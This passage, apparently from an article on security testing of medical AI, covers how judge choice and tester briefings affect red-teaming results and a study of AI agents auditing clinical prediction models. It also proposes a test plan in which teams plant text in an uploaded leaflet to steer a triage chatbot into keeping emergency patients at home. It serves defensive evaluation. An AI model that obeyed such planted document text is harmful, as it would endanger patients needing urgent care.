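Wan and colleagues used one of the researchers as their only human reader, and none of the requests tested medical advice. The judges also agreed on larger effects, with all eight finding a second, stronger attack far more successful than the first. The choice of judge therefore matters most when successes are rare or two products have similar results, as is often the case when a company wants to show that its product is safe.

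Medical answers also need a clinician's judgement. In the John Snow Labs test, GPT-5 rated sympathetic replies too highly when they left out a safety step.

Even the instructions given to testers can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave an AI attacker 45 versions of a briefing, adapted from five real ones, and analyzed 20,812 attacks on five open models.

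| Feature of the briefing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples of harm | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

A careful briefing that defines the harm exactly may therefore produce fewer successful attacks and make the product look safer. But the examples and definitions were fixed parts of the five original briefings, so other differences between those briefings could explain some of these gaps. The attacker was also always an AI model, and people may respond differently to instructions. Deliberately varying the type of harm named in the briefing changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and the choice of target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate cannot be interpreted without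 the attacker's instructions, and that testers should disclose them.

### AI agents as auditors

Many hospitals have nobody who could run such tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) examined whether AI agents (language models that can run commands on a computer) could do the work. Each agent received a clinical prediction model, patient data and a written plan for four checks. It had to write the code, run the checks, combine the results into a score out of 100 and save a report, using at most 40 commands.

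The checks consisted of a gradient attack and tests of whether an attacker could tell which patients were in the training data, whether predicted probabilities matched real outcomes, and how far patients' data lay from the point where the prediction changes. Three of the six prediction models were for breast cancer and three were for deaths in intensive care. Each agent audited each model three times, for 54 runs in total.

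| Agent | Completed audits | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, usually failed by ending the session without saving a report. Once it saved an empty file, and once it got all four checks right but combined them wrongly, giving a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84.

An audit counted as complete if its numbers came close to Eniolade's own, and the audit plan given to the agents outlined every check step by step. The study therefore shows that agents can follow a detailed plan cheaply, but not that they can decide what to attack. All six prediction models were simple ones that work on tables of numbers, so the results do not extend to image classifiers or chatbots.

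Eniolade's scoring system has weaknesses of its own, and no independent reviewer has assessed it. One breast cancer model had an AUC above 0.99 on unaltered data, and the gradient attack reduced it to almost zero. That model still scored 56.84 out of 100 because it did well on other checks. Another breast cancer model resisted the gradient attack completely and scored 90.41, which the system labels as fit for use. But the agents had computed the attack on a much simpler substitute model. Eniolade admits that the model may have been robust, or the substitute may have pointed the attack in useless directions.

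As a positive control, the agent could run the same attack on a model of the same type that Eniolade had deliberately left undefended. If the attack failed there too, the perfect score would be no evidence that the defended model is robust. Capable agents are cheap enough that a hospital could add such controls and repeat the audit after every update, but a person who understands the attacks would still have to design the audit.

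### A test plan for one triage chatbot

Suppose a hospital group wants to put a triage chatbot on its website. A patient describes their symptoms and may upload a document. The chatbot advises the patient to call an ambulance, see a doctor that day, book a routine appointment or treat the problem at home.

The first step is to define the threat model. Here, the attacker sells a home remedy and distributes a leaflet with text meant to influence the chatbot. He wants patients to stay at home and use the remedy, even in an emergency. He can use the public chatbot and see its answers, but not its parameters or instructions. He can change the leaflet but not what patients type. The results will therefore not apply to a patient who lies about her symptoms or an employee who alters the chatbot's instructions.

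Clinicians write 350 emergencies, each as a separate story and not as a variation on a template. The attackers may practise on 50 of them and never see the other 300. The clinicians also write 300 minor complaints. The test then has five parts:

1. **Control arm.** The testers run the 300 unseen emergencies with an honest leaflet for the same remedy. Any dangerous advice here is the chatbot's ordinary error rate.
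2. **Minor complaints.** They run these with the honest leaflet too, to see how often the chatbot sends people to hospital needlessly.
3. **Fixed round.** They add a known type of attack to the leaflet and run it once on each unseen emergency.
4. **Adaptive round.** Five teams work separately for two weeks. Each has 1,000 attempts on the practice cases and may revise its leaflet after every answer. It then hands over its best leaflet, which the testers run once on each unseen emergency.
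5. **Positive control.** Each team does the same against a copy of the chatbot with its safeguards switched off, without knowing which version is which.

The adaptive round copies what the seller could do, which is to rehearse on the public chatbot and then distribute the leaflet that works best. Having the teams hand over a finished leaflet also makes the statistics easier to interpret. The 300 unseen emergencies show how often that leaflet works on cases like these, and the rule of three applies if it never works. They do not show whether someone could write a better leaflet, and evidence on that depends on the number and skill of the teams. All five teams get the same briefing, which the hospital publishes with the results.

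This produces 3,900 answers. Two clinicians score all of them in random order, without knowing which leaflet or version of the chatbot was involved, and a third settles disagreements. At a minute per answer, scoring takes each of the two about 65 hours. The clinicians agree beforehand that an answer is dangerous if a patient who followed it would not get emergency care in time. Telling a heart attack patient to book an appointment therefore counts, but mentioning the remedy does not. The honest leaflet also names the remedy, so the clinicians can't tell from a mention of it that an answer came from an attack. A team succeeds if its leaflet causes at least ten more dangerous answers than the honest one.

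If a team succeeds, the developer fixes the weakness and the test starts again. The clinicians write new emergencies, because the developer may have seen the old ones. The teams get a new set of attempts and a description of the fix, which they must try to get around. A defence that stops fixed attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps revising them, as the defence for multi-agent medical systems did. The minor complaints matter most at this stage, since a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would pass every attack test.

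The hospital should report every round, not just the last. If a chatbot that is still unsafe has a 20% chance of passing each round, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

The claim that the hospital may make depends on the result:

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Honest leaflet, 0 of 300 answers dangerous | Without an attack, the chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of emergencies like these |
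| Fixed attack, 0 of 300 dangerous | The same limit holds for this one attack |
| One team's leaflet, 60 of 300 dangerous, honest leaflet 0 | An outsider with 1,000 attempts can cause dangerous advice in about 20% of such emergencies, and a better attacker might do more |
| All five teams fail against both versions | None about resistance to attack, because the teams could not beat even the unprotected copy |
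| All five teams beat the copy but fail against the real chatbot | Five capable teams failed within these limits |

Even in the best of these results, where all five attack campaigns failed, the calculation behind the rule of three allows a chance as high as 45% that the next similar team will succeed. To bring that limit below 10%, the hospital would need 29 out of 29 teams to fail.

Most hospitals couldn't pay for that, but they could change the design instead. Before the language model reads any document, ordinary software could ask patients about chest pain, trouble breathing and other emergency signs, as with the bleeding questions proposed in Utah. It could send anyone who answers "yes" straight to emergency care. The teams could then focus on the emergencies that those questions miss.
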